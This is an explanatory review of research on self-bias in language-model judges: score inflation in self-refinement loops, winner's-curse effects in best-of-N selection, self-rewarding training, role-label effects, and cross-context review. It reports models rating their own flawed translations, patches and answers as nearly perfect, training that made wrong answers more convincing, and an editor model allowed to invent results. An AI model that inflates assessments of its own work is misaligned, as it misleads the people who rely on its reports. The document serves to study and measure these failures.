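The judge's mistakes are easiest to see in the word task. One list included "item" and "pull". GPT-4 wrote a long sentence that contained neither word, and its feedback was "all covered". GPT-4 included every word in about 40% of its first attempts, and GPT-3.5 in about 2%. Even so, GPT-4 overrated its early drafts more than GPT-3.5 did, presumably because one or two missing words are harder to spot than ten.

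For translation, the standard is mostly BLEURT, a trained program that compares a translation with a reference translation and gives a score of roughly 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues converted BLEURT scores to the human scale by matching percentiles in 28,125 translations that had both BLEURT and human scores. For example, a translation at the 30th percentile on BLEURT gets the human score at the 30th percentile. Most of the paper's translation results are therefore disagreements between two programs, the LLM judge and BLEURT, and only BLEURT had the reference translation.

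### Bias and distance skewness

The paper measures inflation with two statistics. *Bias* is the judge's score minus the true score, averaged over n texts:

bias = (1/n) × Σ (judge's scoreᵢ − true scoreᵢ)

This is the average score gap, leniency included, although the paper calls it "self-bias".

An average can also hide a lopsided pattern. Suppose a judge scores three translations one point too low and a fourth three points too high. The bias is zero, although the judge badly overrates one text in four. *Distance skewness* picks this up. For score gaps x₁ to xₙ, it is:

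distance skewness = 1 − (Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|) / (Σ |xᵢ + xⱼ|)

Both sums run over all pairs of texts, including each text paired with itself. The result is 0 if the gaps lie symmetrically around zero, and 1 if every gap has the same nonzero value. In the example, the sums are 24 and 36, so the distance skewness is 1/3. This measure doesn't show the direction of the error, because a judge that is always two points too harsh and one that is always two points too generous both get a 1.

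### One human rater

A graduate student checked Yoruba translations by three models, 50 first drafts and 50 drafts after ten rounds for each model. The student compared each translation with the reference and marked errors on the same scale the judge used.

| Model | Draft | Human score | Model's own score | Bias | Distance skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | first | −15.0 | −6.92 | 8.06 | 0.452 |
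| GPT-4 | after ten rounds | −15.1 | −0.52 | 14.6 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5 | first | −22.2 | −2.61 | 19.6 | 0.803 |
| GPT-3.5 | after ten rounds | −21.9 | −0.03 | 21.9 | 0.885 |
| Gemini | first | −17.3 | −8.92 | 9.62 | 0.455 |
| Gemini | after ten rounds | −18.3 | −0.72 | 17.6 | 0.766 |

(Gemini's raw scores for the first draft give a bias of 8.4, not 9.62, so one of the paper's figures must be wrong. The increase is large either way.)

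The human scores barely changed, while all three models ended up rating their translations as nearly perfect. GPT-3.5's bias rose by only 2.3 points because it had already given its first drafts an average score of −2.61, which left almost no room for higher scores.

More than half of GPT-4's final bias, and about 90% of GPT-3.5's, was present before any revision. This bias could arise without favouritism, because a model with weak Yoruba will mistranslate a sentence and then miss the mistake for the same reason. The model also had no reference translation to check against.

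Only one student rated the 300 translations. Xu and colleagues report that all of their human annotation took six hours, so the student had at most 72 seconds for each, and they don't mention whether the student knew which draft was which. The size of the bias depends on how strict the student was. The increase in bias between drafts is more reliable, because a strict rater would be strict about both.

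### The four-month-old mice

One Yoruba sentence quotes a diabetes researcher, and the reference translation speaks of "4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that used to be diabetic". GPT-4 translated and revised it as follows:

| Version | GPT-4's translation | Human score | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | "At this point, we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 |
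| First revision | "Currently, we have four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −12 | −10 |
| Second revision | "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | −11 | 0 |

The first draft turns the animals' age into their number, calls the mice rats, and reverses the finding that they had recovered from diabetes. All three mistakes remain in the second revision. The revisions mostly changed the opening words and the verb after the quotation, which went from "added" to "clarified" to "elaborated". GPT-4 gave the first draft the same score as the human did, so it was able to find fault with this sentence, but it found none after two rewordings.

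The judge could not see its first verdict when it gave the last one. It may have missed the errors because the wording had changed, or its answer may have changed only because it was run again.

### Why keeping the best-scored draft inflates scores

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring draft will produce inflated scores even if the judge is right on average. Suppose every draft of a text deserves a 6, and the judge gives each one a 5 or a 7 with equal probability. A single draft then scores 6 on average. With two drafts, the higher score is a 5 only if both drafts get a 5, which happens a quarter of the time, so the kept draft scores 6.5 on average even though it still deserves a 6. With four drafts, the average is almost 6.9.

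Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. If the judge's errors follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of four equally good drafts scores 1.03 standard deviations too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 16 scores 1.77 too high (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*). Hu and Tang also calculate what happens when a revision makes the text one point worse and the scoring error has a standard deviation of one point. The loop would accept such a revision 16% of the time. The score would overstate an accepted revision by about 1.5 points, so the loop would record an average gain of half a point.

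This rule also prevents the judge's score for the current draft from falling. The loop in *Pride and Prejudice* should therefore produce a rising curve of judge scores whether or not the judge becomes more generous.

Selection might explain the whole 6.4-point rise in GPT-4's own scores in the human-checked sample. Each sentence had up to eleven drafts, and the highest of eleven random draws lies about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, so scoring noise with a standard deviation of about 4 points would be enough. That much noise is plausible, because spotting or missing one major translation error changes a score by 5 points. But the calculation assumes that scoring errors are independent, and successive drafts of one sentence are very similar. It also ignores the upper limit of 0 on scores.

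Hu and Tang show how large the effect can get without an LLM judge. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions, and a program scored each rewrite on questions with known answers. In each round, the best of four rewrites replaced the current instructions if it scored higher. When every round used the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Most rewrites after the first made the instructions worse.

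In the translation loop, selection alone could produce much of the inflation. It can't explain the gap in the essay experiment, because there the author continued from every revision, including those that scored lower than the previous draft.

### More samples, more bias

Xu and colleagues also tested selection without revision. Three models each wrote several independent translations of the same Yoruba sentence, scored them one at a time, and kept the one with the highest score. The table shows the bias of the kept translation.

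| Translations per sentence | Llama 2 7B | Mixtral 8x7B | DeepSeekMoE 16B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.75 | 12.4 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 19.8 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| 16 | 20.7 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| 32 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 18.5 |

With one translation there is nothing to select from, so 8.75 is Llama's ordinary bias. Choosing the best of 32 translations more than doubles that bias. The judge never saw feedback or another draft, and it did not change between the rows.

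The bell curve fits Llama's numbers only roughly. The increase at four samples implies an error of about 5 points. An error of that size should add about 9 points of bias at 16 samples, but the actual increase was 12. Real scores cluster more than a bell curve predicts, because a translation gets a 0, the perfect score, whenever the judge reports no errors. By eight samples, most sentences probably had at least one translation with a perfect score, which would explain why the bias hardly grows after that.

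Mixtral's bias fell at first, from 12.4 to 10.1, perhaps by chance or perhaps because Mixtral judged well enough to pick slightly better translations. Selection helps only if a judge can rank several answers to the same prompt, and a judge can be bad at this while looking accurate overall. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four top marks, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74.

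Choosing the translation with the highest score can favor the judge's consistent errors as well as its random ones. A judge might consistently miss reversed meanings in sentences that read smoothly, and the best-scored translation would then tend to be smooth but wrong. Scoring the chosen translation again would help distinguish the two kinds of error, since only the consistent ones should usually recur. Xu and colleagues don't report such a test.

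They present the sampling experiment as a warning about *self-rewarding*, which trains a model on whichever of its own answers it scores highest. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites them for the claim that such training loops amplify self-bias. But they only sampled and selected answers, and didn't train a model on the results.

### Fluency and the paraphrasing test

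The revisions did make the translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic metric called UniEval. The mice sentence roughly fits this result, since it reads as decent English even though it gets the facts wrong.

This finding has held up with newer models. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, had nine models, including GPT-5.2, revise literary translations in seven language pairs. When human raters compared versions, 98% preferred the revised one for fluency, but their preferences on faithfulness to the original were much more mixed. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model pulls the text toward its own way of writing more than it repairs errors. If judges favour text familiar to them, each revision would slightly raise the score from a judge of the same model, even without any selection.

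Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's own wording raises its scores. They used a separate translation system, Madlad400-10b, to translate 100 Yoruba sentences, then asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase the translations without trying to improve them. Before paraphrasing, GPT-4 and Gemini scored the translations below the BLEURT-based standard. After paraphrasing, the BLEURT scores fell but the models rated their paraphrases as improvements, so the bias of all three rose.

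Of the paper's experiments, this one comes closest to measuring self-preference because it includes texts by another author. However, BLEURT measures similarity to a reference, so a paraphrase may lose points just for using different words. The experiment also didn't have any model judge another model's paraphrases. Perhaps GPT-4 would have rated Gemini's rewording as highly as its own, as Żatuchin's findings on shared taste suggest.

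### Larger models

GPT-4 and Gemini showed less bias than the other four models on the translation task. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of size more directly by running the Yoruba loop with the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. The 70B version showed less bias than the smaller two, and its bias levelled off after the fifth round while theirs continued to grow.

A larger model is probably a better judge of Yoruba translations. If its errors are also smaller, the loop has less chance error to select for. But the result covers one model family and one language, and the standard was again BLEURT. GPT-4's early overconfidence in the word task is also a reason not to generalise from this result.

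### Feedback from a model that had read the reference

Replacing the judge was the remedy that worked best. For five rounds, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini revised their Yoruba translations using feedback from InstructScore, a model trained to mark translation errors. The translations' BLEURT scores rose steadily, which hadn't happened when the models used their own feedback, and the bias was much lower.

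The mice sentence improved too. The first draft had an InstructScore of −10 and a human score of −11. GPT-4's next version, which had "four mice without diabetes that were diabetic", got a human score of −2, and the one after that, which had "4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that were diabetic", got −1.

However, InstructScore reads the reference translation. It gave GPT-4 only the location, type and severity of each error, without a correction, so GPT-4 must have been able to produce the right words once it knew where the errors were. This is useful evidence about the model writing the translation, but much weaker evidence about external judges, because a developer who already has a correct translation doesn't need a model to write one.

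The experiment changes both the judge and whether it sees the reference translation. An outside model might do no better than GPT-4 without the reference, and GPT-4 might do as well as InstructScore if it had the reference. BLEURT also compares translations with the reference, so feedback that steers the author toward the reference will raise the BLEURT score almost automatically.

### Revising papers against LLM reviews

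In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) ran a similar loop on 984 research papers submitted to language-technology conferences. Qwen3.6-35B was both reviewer and editor. As reviewer, it read only the current version of the paper, with no earlier versions, reviews or scores. As editor, it read that version and its review, and proposed an edit to address one criticism. After ten rounds, the researchers compared the final score with the first.

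Another call to the model checked that each edit was of a permitted type and matched the paper's text. Unlike the translation loop, this one then applied the edit whether or not the next score was higher. The researchers also included a control that *Pride and Prejudice* lacks, in which Qwen reviewed the unedited papers again.

| Editing instructions | Score rose | Score stayed the same | Score fell |
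|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Superficial edits, optimising for the score | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Minor edits to "game" the review | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Anything, including invented results | 36% | 36% | 28% |

The abstract's main figure is that scores rose for 36% of papers, but 27% would have risen if the author had just asked for another score without editing the paper. The average effect of the superficial edits was statistically significant but small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

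This effect is much weaker than in the translation loop, and the lack of selection is probably one reason. An author who submitted the version with the best review would see a larger gain, and could get some of it by having the same unedited paper reviewed ten times and keeping the best review. Ten small edits also change a long paper much less than a rewrite changes one sentence.

Allowing the editor to invent results didn't help much. The editor mostly added descriptions of experiments nobody had run, and Hatzel and colleagues suggest that these may have introduced contradictions that the reviewer then penalised.

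Human reviewers didn't read the edited papers, so the small gain could be inflation or a real improvement in clarity. It's also unclear whether Qwen's score was worth raising. On a five-point scale, it was an average of 0.74 points away from the human score, while a constant guess of 2.5 would have been 0.68 points away.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) runs the training experiment missing from *Pride and Prejudice*, but for mathematics. Qwen3 models answered grade-school problems several times and judged the answers. The judge saw the problem, the final answer and the written reasoning, but not the correct answer or any earlier attempts or verdicts. The training then made the model more likely to produce the kind of answer it had accepted and less likely to produce the kind it had rejected.

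After two rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model approved 93.8% of its own answers to new problems, up from 71.6%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded the model for correct answers instead, the judge's scores didn't inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, so the inflation came from using the judge's verdicts as the reward, not from training itself.

The training had changed the answers more than the judge. When Zhou gave the new answers to the original, untrained judge, it accepted 89% of the wrong ones, compared with 65% before the training. Acceptance of wrong answers also rose among judges from other companies, from 76% to 92% for Gemma and from 48% to 57% for Llama. This isn't self-preference in the strict sense, since these models hadn't written the answers.

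The 20% accuracy is partly artificial because Zhou suppressed the models' reasoning to leave plenty of wrong answers for the judge to approve. The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the models could reason step by step, they got 76% to 88% right and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. With Gemma as both author and judge, the effect appeared in only three of five training runs.

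Zhou also repeated Xu and colleagues' sampling test on programming problems, where running the code shows whether it works. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them. For a single program, its approval rate was 20 points higher than the share that worked. For the program it rated highest out of 16, the gap was 58.8 points, while the share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. This supports the winner's-curse reading of the translation results without relying on BLEURT or a single human rater.

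The most practical result is a remedy that needs no reference answer. Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring had little effect, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer first and accept the other answer only if the two matched. This reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%, even though it could see the other answer the whole time. Zheng and colleagues' reference method is similar, with GPT-4's separate solution as the standard.

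The judge has to be able to solve the problem, though, and this one got 93% of them right when it worked alone. On the programming problems, committing to a solution first made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its own programs were wrong. Xu and colleagues had found something similar in mathematics. They replaced the judge's verdict with a majority vote among ten new solutions by the same model, and the bias still grew.

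An essay has no final answer to write down and compare. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a detailed rubric before reading the text, and leaves this for future work.

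## The same text as the model's own message or as a user's message

Because the application sets the role labels, a researcher can show a judge the same text as its own earlier message or as a user's message and change nothing else. For any one text:

shift = score as the model's own message − score as a user's message

The text's quality, length and style are the same in both conditions, so they can't explain a difference between the two scores, and neither can the judge's general leniency. The researcher needs an outside standard only to find out which one is closer to the truth.

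An experimenter can also leave the text in the user message and tell the judge "you wrote this". The evidence so far suggests that this works differently from presenting the text as the model's own message.

### Errors a model corrects for a user but not for itself

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models questions with wrong answers. In the simplest set, the question might be 1 + 1 and the answer 3. The wrong answer came either in the user's message, after the question, or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In the paper's example, the model corrects the 3 and explains addition at some length when the 3 is in the user's message, but ends its turn without adding anything when the 3 is in its own reply.

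The other two sets contain 1,313 word problems with an error that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solution, and 448 harder mathematics problems with errors that LLMs had really made. Tsui measured how often a model still reached the right final answer and calculated:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own message ÷ accuracy with the same error in the user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, recovered from 99.7% of the errors in the trivial questions when they were in the user's message and 42.7% when they were in its own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%. If a model never recovers from the user's errors, the formula is undefined, and Tsui sets the blind spot to zero because the model may not know the right answer.

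Across 14 open-weight models that don't produce long reasoning before they answer, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Their average accuracies were:

| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own message | Own message, with "Wait" added after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

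Models varied widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own message, and Qwen3 32B from 0.4%. Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can also be large when the absolute difference is small. On the harder problems, Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 89%, but its accuracy fell only from 18.1% to 2.0%.

This design doesn't quite test judging, because nobody asks the model to check its reply. A user who types a question followed by a wrong answer is practically asking for a correction, whereas little prompts the model to continue after its own finished reply. Tsui acknowledges that the role label and the position in the conversation change together, and therefore makes claims only about conversational role, not authorship.

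The last column of the table supports that caution. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could mostly find errors in their own messages once prompted to reconsider. A judge always has such a prompt because it is instructed to give a verdict, so 64.5% is probably a poor estimate of how much a judge overlooks in its own work.

It is also a poor guide to current reasoning models, whose blind spot was small and sometimes negative. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In typical sets of example conversations, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while in two large sets written by reasoning models the medians were 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that contain corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

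Most of the errors in the experiment did not come from the tested models. When three small models had made a mistake themselves and left it uncorrected, moving it to the user's message led to a correction in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. The models may have been unable to correct the rest. Similarly, Roytburg and colleagues found that judges' apparent favouritism often arose because they couldn't answer the question.

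### Rating a patch in three positions

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, did ask for a verdict. They used SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that check whether a proposed change to the code, called a *patch*, solves the problem. They chose problems that a Llama 70B model had failed to solve, so that there would be plenty of plausible but wrong patches. A model wrote a patch and rated its correctness from 1 to 10 with a fixed rubric, under three conditions:

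- *New context*: the user's message contains the patch, described only as a proposed patch, and asks for a rating.
- *Same turn*: the user asks the model to write a patch and then rate it, and the model does both in one reply.
- *Following turn*: the patch is in an assistant message, and the next user message asks the model to rate the patch above.

The researchers used *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separate working patches from failing ones. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

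Suppose a judge rates two working patches 9 and 8, and two failing ones 6 and 3. Both working patches are rated above both failing ones, so AUROC is 1. If the judge raises the failing 6 to a 9, the working patch is rated higher in two of the four working-failing pairs, tied in one and lower in one, and AUROC drops to 0.625. Raising all four ratings by one point would have left it at 1. AUROC therefore drops when inflation lifts a failing patch's rating level with or above a working patch's, but not when the judge is equally lenient toward every patch.

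When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the results were:

| Where the patch appeared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New context, in the user's message | 0.99 |
| Following turn | 0.92 |
| Same turn | 0.89 |

In the new context, GPT-5 would put the wrong patch ahead in about 1 comparison out of 100. In the following turn that rises to 8, and in the same turn to 11. (The 0.99 is surprisingly high for a judge that only reads the code, so these problems may have been easy to judge.)

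The inflation was largest for failing patches. Working patches gained less, perhaps partly because their ratings were already high and couldn't rise much further. Either way, a developer gets inflated scores mainly on patches that should have scored low.

Khullar and colleagues also had models rate every option in a multiple-choice question, choose one, and then rate all the options again. Models tended to rate their chosen option higher the second time. The researchers compared its ratings with those of the other options to rule out a general effect of seeing an answer in the prompt. But a model may also work out the answer while choosing, which would justify a higher second rating, so the results with patches are better evidence.

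### When another model wrote the patch

Khullar and colleagues had models rate each other's patches as well as their own, to separate apparent authorship from real authorship. They compared the ratings given in the following turn with those given in the new context. The difference between the two ratings was largest when the rater had written the patch, and it often disappeared when another model had written it.

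So the role label isn't enough to produce the full effect. Style can't explain why the same judge gives one patch two different ratings, but it may affect which patches' ratings shift. A model that detects its own style, as Panickssery and colleagues suggest some do, might treat an assistant message as its own only if the wording fits. Predictable wording could have the same effect even if the model doesn't recognize the style as its own.

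The paper's most quotable comparison on this point is weaker than it looks. It gives an AUROC of 0.99 in both the same turn and the following turn when the rater hadn't written the patch, against 0.89 and 0.92 when it had. But the 0.99 figures come from Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's patches, and the lower ones from GPT-5 rating those patches. The comparison changes the rater and keeps the writer, so Claude may just be less sensitive to where a patch appears. (The same-turn figure for Claude is also hard to interpret, because the paper states elsewhere that it doesn't present same-turn results for other models' output.)

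The full grid of raters and writers is better evidence because it shows how the same rater treats patches by different writers. A weak writer produces more failing patches, which attract more inflation, but that should raise the shift for every model that rates its patches. Khullar and colleagues instead found the shift concentrated in the cells where a model rates its own patches. However, according to the appendix, the raters in these tests were told that another model wrote the patch. If so, the self-rating cells differ from the others in the prompt as well as in who wrote the patch.

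A commenter on the forum post *Self-Attribution Bias*, which presents the same work, asked whether the effect might come from the rated text appearing twice in the prompt, or from the process that led to that text. The printed prompt for the following turn contains the patch only once. The effect also remained when the researchers removed the reasoning before the patch, so that process isn't essential either.

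Each of these tests involves one patch and one rating. Khullar and colleagues didn't study long conversations, so it's unknown whether or how the shift would change over five rounds of drafts and feedback. A loop with separate prompts for drafting and judging usually gives the judge each draft in a user message, as in the new context here. The position effect is more relevant to a developer who asks for a draft and a score in a single chat.

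### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Khullar and colleagues also tested explicit statements of authorship. They kept the patches in the user's message and either told the rater that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or said nothing about authorship. Each rater's average ratings in the three conditions were usually within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The researchers conclude that implied authorship produces the bias and that stating authorship doesn't reliably do so. However, in this test the raters scored the patches on something other than correctness.

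Chae and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their blind experiment, described earlier, ten models scored selections of story ingredients and showed no clear self-preference after statistical controls. A second experiment added labels. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally when blind. The judge then scored each selection under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", so half of the labels were false. The average scores on the 7-point scale were:

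| Who really made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 | +0.42 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 | +0.43 |

Presenting a text as the judge's own message rather than a user's raised its score by about 0.43 points, and the real author made practically no difference. The increase was larger for originality (0.53) than for coherence (0.29).

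All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but not in the same way. Compared with its blind scores, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labelled as its own by 0.28 points and barely changed the rest. GPT-5.5 didn't change its scores for "own" selections but lowered the others by 0.34. Six judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, did some of both. A judge can therefore rank text labelled as its own ahead of rival text without scoring it higher than it would blind, and comparing only the two labels wouldn't show whether the judge had raised one score or lowered the other.

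Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals that the models had written and another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so it doesn't just make a judge more generous. Perhaps the judges associated their own proposals with ambition, or perhaps ideas that seem more novel also seem harder to carry out.

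A third experiment used multiple-choice questions with known answers. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, first instructed seven models to argue for wrong options. In a new conversation, the model answered the same question, and if it was right, the researchers showed it the argument and asked again. One version named no author for the argument, and the other added a note that the model had produced this reasoning in an earlier session when asked the same question.

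| Model | Abandoned the right answer, no author given | Abandoned it, argument labelled as its own | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 |

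The average increase was 7.1 points, but some of this could be a sensible response to a misleading note, which doesn't mention that the researchers had ordered the model to defend a wrong option. If a model really had argued for another option when it got the same question, that would be a reason to doubt its current answer. No version credited the argument to another model or a person, so the experiment can't show whether "you" is more persuasive than any other named source.

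### Why the results on labels differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large effect. Chae and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 points for story ingredients, which is about 7% of their scale's range, and an effect of about 2% for research proposals. Khullar and colleagues report differences of up to half a point on a ten-point scale, or about 5%. Only the effect for story ingredients seems to exceed that.

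Differences between the tasks may explain some of the remaining difference. A selection of story ingredients has no correct score, so a judge has little besides the label to tell two good ones apart. A patch contains more evidence of its quality. Consistent with this, the effect is smaller for proposals, which have more content to assess. Chae and colleagues note that they haven't tested tasks with checkable answers. Nikeghbal and colleagues found an effect on such a task, but they measured whether a model changes its answer, not how it scores a text.

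The difference in models could matter just as much. The two studies of ratings have no model in common, and the models that rated patches are at least a generation older. In the table above, the same sentence changed one model's result by less than a point and another's by almost 19, so the choice of models alone could turn a clear average effect into a negligible one.

The wording also differs. The label described the story ingredients as ones the judge had picked as most useful for a story, which implies a considered opinion. A statement that the judge wrote a patch implies less about the patch's quality. None of the papers varies the wording enough to test whether this difference matters.

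Naming an author most likely has a real but usually small effect, which the test by Khullar and colleagues wasn't designed to rule out. This effect also seems to differ from the one they found for assistant messages. The label had the same effect whether it was true or false, while placing the text in an assistant message had the most effect when the judge had really written it. But that difference could be due to the material, since ready-made story ingredients contain no wording for a judge to recognise.

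A single experiment that varied the message's role, stated author and real author could show whether telling a judge that another model wrote the text cancels the effect of seeing it in an assistant message. If it did, developers would have a very simple remedy.

### How models mark their own messages

A role label can change a judge's score only if the model represents the same words differently in an assistant message and a user message. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in 25 open-weight models from 14 developers. They placed short, neutral descriptions in an assistant, user or system message. The models hadn't written these texts, so the experiment concerns the role assigned by the conversation, not real authorship.

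A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. Some difference between roles is unavoidable, because the label is part of the input. The system message provides a comparison. For each layer, the researchers calculated:

R = distance between the user and system versions ÷ average distance from the assistant version to the other two

If all three versions are equally far apart, R is 1. If the user and system versions are 1 unit apart and the assistant version is 4 units from both, R is 0.25, and the assistant message stands out. Li and colleagues count a layer as marking the model's own message if the assistant version is the odd one out in at least 80% of the texts. Thirteen of the 25 models had such a layer beyond the first third of their depth. In the other twelve, the assistant version differed from the user and system versions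 no more than those two differed from each other.

The researchers then asked each model who had written the message: the model, the user or the system. Seven models answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages. All seven were among the 13 with the internal mark. If the mark and the answers were unrelated, this overlap would happen by chance about 4 times in 1,000. Qwen3.8 27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for an assistant message and at most 0.07 for the others.

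Li and colleagues tested whether the mark causes the answer by editing it in six of the seven models, one of them both with and without reasoning. While a model processed an assistant message, they replaced a small part of its internal representation with the values from the same text in a user message. The models then almost stopped claiming the message, with "you" falling to 7% or less in every case. The reverse edit made models claim user messages as their own, although only slightly in some models. Random edits of the same size had much less effect.

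The edits didn't affect how well the models answered questions about the content. The models answered at least 93% correctly when asked for the last number in the message or to multiply two unrelated numbers, regardless of the role or edit. A model can therefore read a text equally well as its own message or as a user's. These results fit a change in how a judge rates an error better than a failure to read the text, but answering a question about one number is much easier than reviewing a patch.

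For Qwen3.8 27B, the mark depends heavily on an empty reasoning block that the model's template adds to earlier assistant messages. The template is the fixed format that turns a list of messages into one input. When the researchers removed this block, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10 in the mode without reasoning. With reasoning, the model still identified 63% of its messages as its own. A template setting that developers may overlook could therefore change a judge's behaviour.

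Li and colleagues didn't ask for any scores, so the link between the mark and inflation is still a conjecture. Tsui came closer to a causal test by shifting the internal state of two small models away from its usual value for the model's own message and towards the value for a user's. On the word problems, Llama 3.1 8B then recovered from 31.4% of the errors in its own message, up from 1.9%, and Qwen2.5 7B from 60.8%, up from 19.0%. When the errors were in the user's message, the models recovered from 65.2% and 89.5% of them, respectively. But Tsui didn't test a third role, such as the system message, so it isn't clear whether the edit removes something specific to the model's own messages or a more general difference between roles.

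The mark also can't fully explain what Khullar and colleagues found, because it appears for any text in an assistant message, including text the model never wrote, while the shift they found was strongest for a model's own patches. Perhaps a judge raises a score only when the text has both the mark and familiar wording.

In the models with the mark, the role also changes which words the model predicts next as it reads the message, which further complicates the familiarity explanation. The same essay could therefore have a lower perplexity for a judge as an assistant message than as a user message. Li and colleagues measured how much the predictions differ, but not whether the essay's actual words become more likely. Measuring perplexity and scores for the same essays in both positions would show whether a judge that scores an essay higher as its own message also has a lower perplexity for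 it there.

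## Review in the same session or in a new one

A developer who worries about a judge's conversation history can easily copy the text into a new conversation and ask for a review there, a practice sometimes called *Cross-Context Review*. The model then reads the text with no drafts, feedback or scores before it, much like the offline judge in the essay experiment.

Moving the review to a new session changes several things at once. The earlier conversation disappears, the text appears in a user's message instead of the model's own, and the reviewer usually no longer sees the original request. Even a clear benefit wouldn't show which of these changes mattered. The benefit in the best-known experiment on the method also turned out to be less clear than its first version claimed.

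### Planted errors in thirty texts

The 2026 experiment used Claude Opus 4.6 and 30 Korean texts about software (code, technical documents and presentation scripts). The researcher planted 150 errors in them. In one text, a business-day calculator counts Saturdays as working days. Another, a presentation script, credits the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, to OpenAI instead of Anthropic.

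The model reviewed every text under four conditions:

| Condition | What the reviewer reads | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same session, one review | the conversation that produced the text | 27.1% |
| Same session, repeated review | that conversation and the first review | 21.7% |
| New session with the original prompt | the original request and the text | 23.8% |
| New session with the text alone (Cross-Context Review) | the text | 28.6% |

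The reviewer had to list each problem with its location, a description and a suggested fix. A program then compared the list with the planted errors, looking for nearby locations and shared keywords. F1 combines two measures of how well they match:

precision = findings that match a planted error ÷ all findings

recall = planted errors found ÷ all planted errors

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

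Suppose a text contains five planted errors, and a review lists eight problems, two of them real. Its precision is 25%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 31%. A longer review that lists 18 problems, three of them real, has a higher recall of 60% but a precision of 17%, so its F1 is lower, at 26%.

F1 doesn't measure score inflation, because it drops whether a judge misses errors or invents them. Missing errors probably leads a judge to overrate a text, while inventing them probably leads it to underrate the text. Recall is the component of F1 closest to a measure of leniency. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show how far the reviews in any of the four conditions are from a competent person's opinion.

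### What the correction changed

In the first version, reviewing the text alone in a new session worked better than all three alternatives, including a single review in the same session (p = 0.008). The second version averages the results over several runs and leaves out one run of that same-session review because its records couldn't be checked.

Only one of the new session's three advantages remains clear after an adjustment for multiple comparisons. The new session still beats the repeated review in the same session (p = 0.004). Its lead over the new session with the original prompt is 4.8 points (p = 0.057), and its lead over a single review in the same session is only 1.5 points (p = 0.26). If the session made no difference, a gap of at least 1.5 points would still appear in about a quarter of such experiments.

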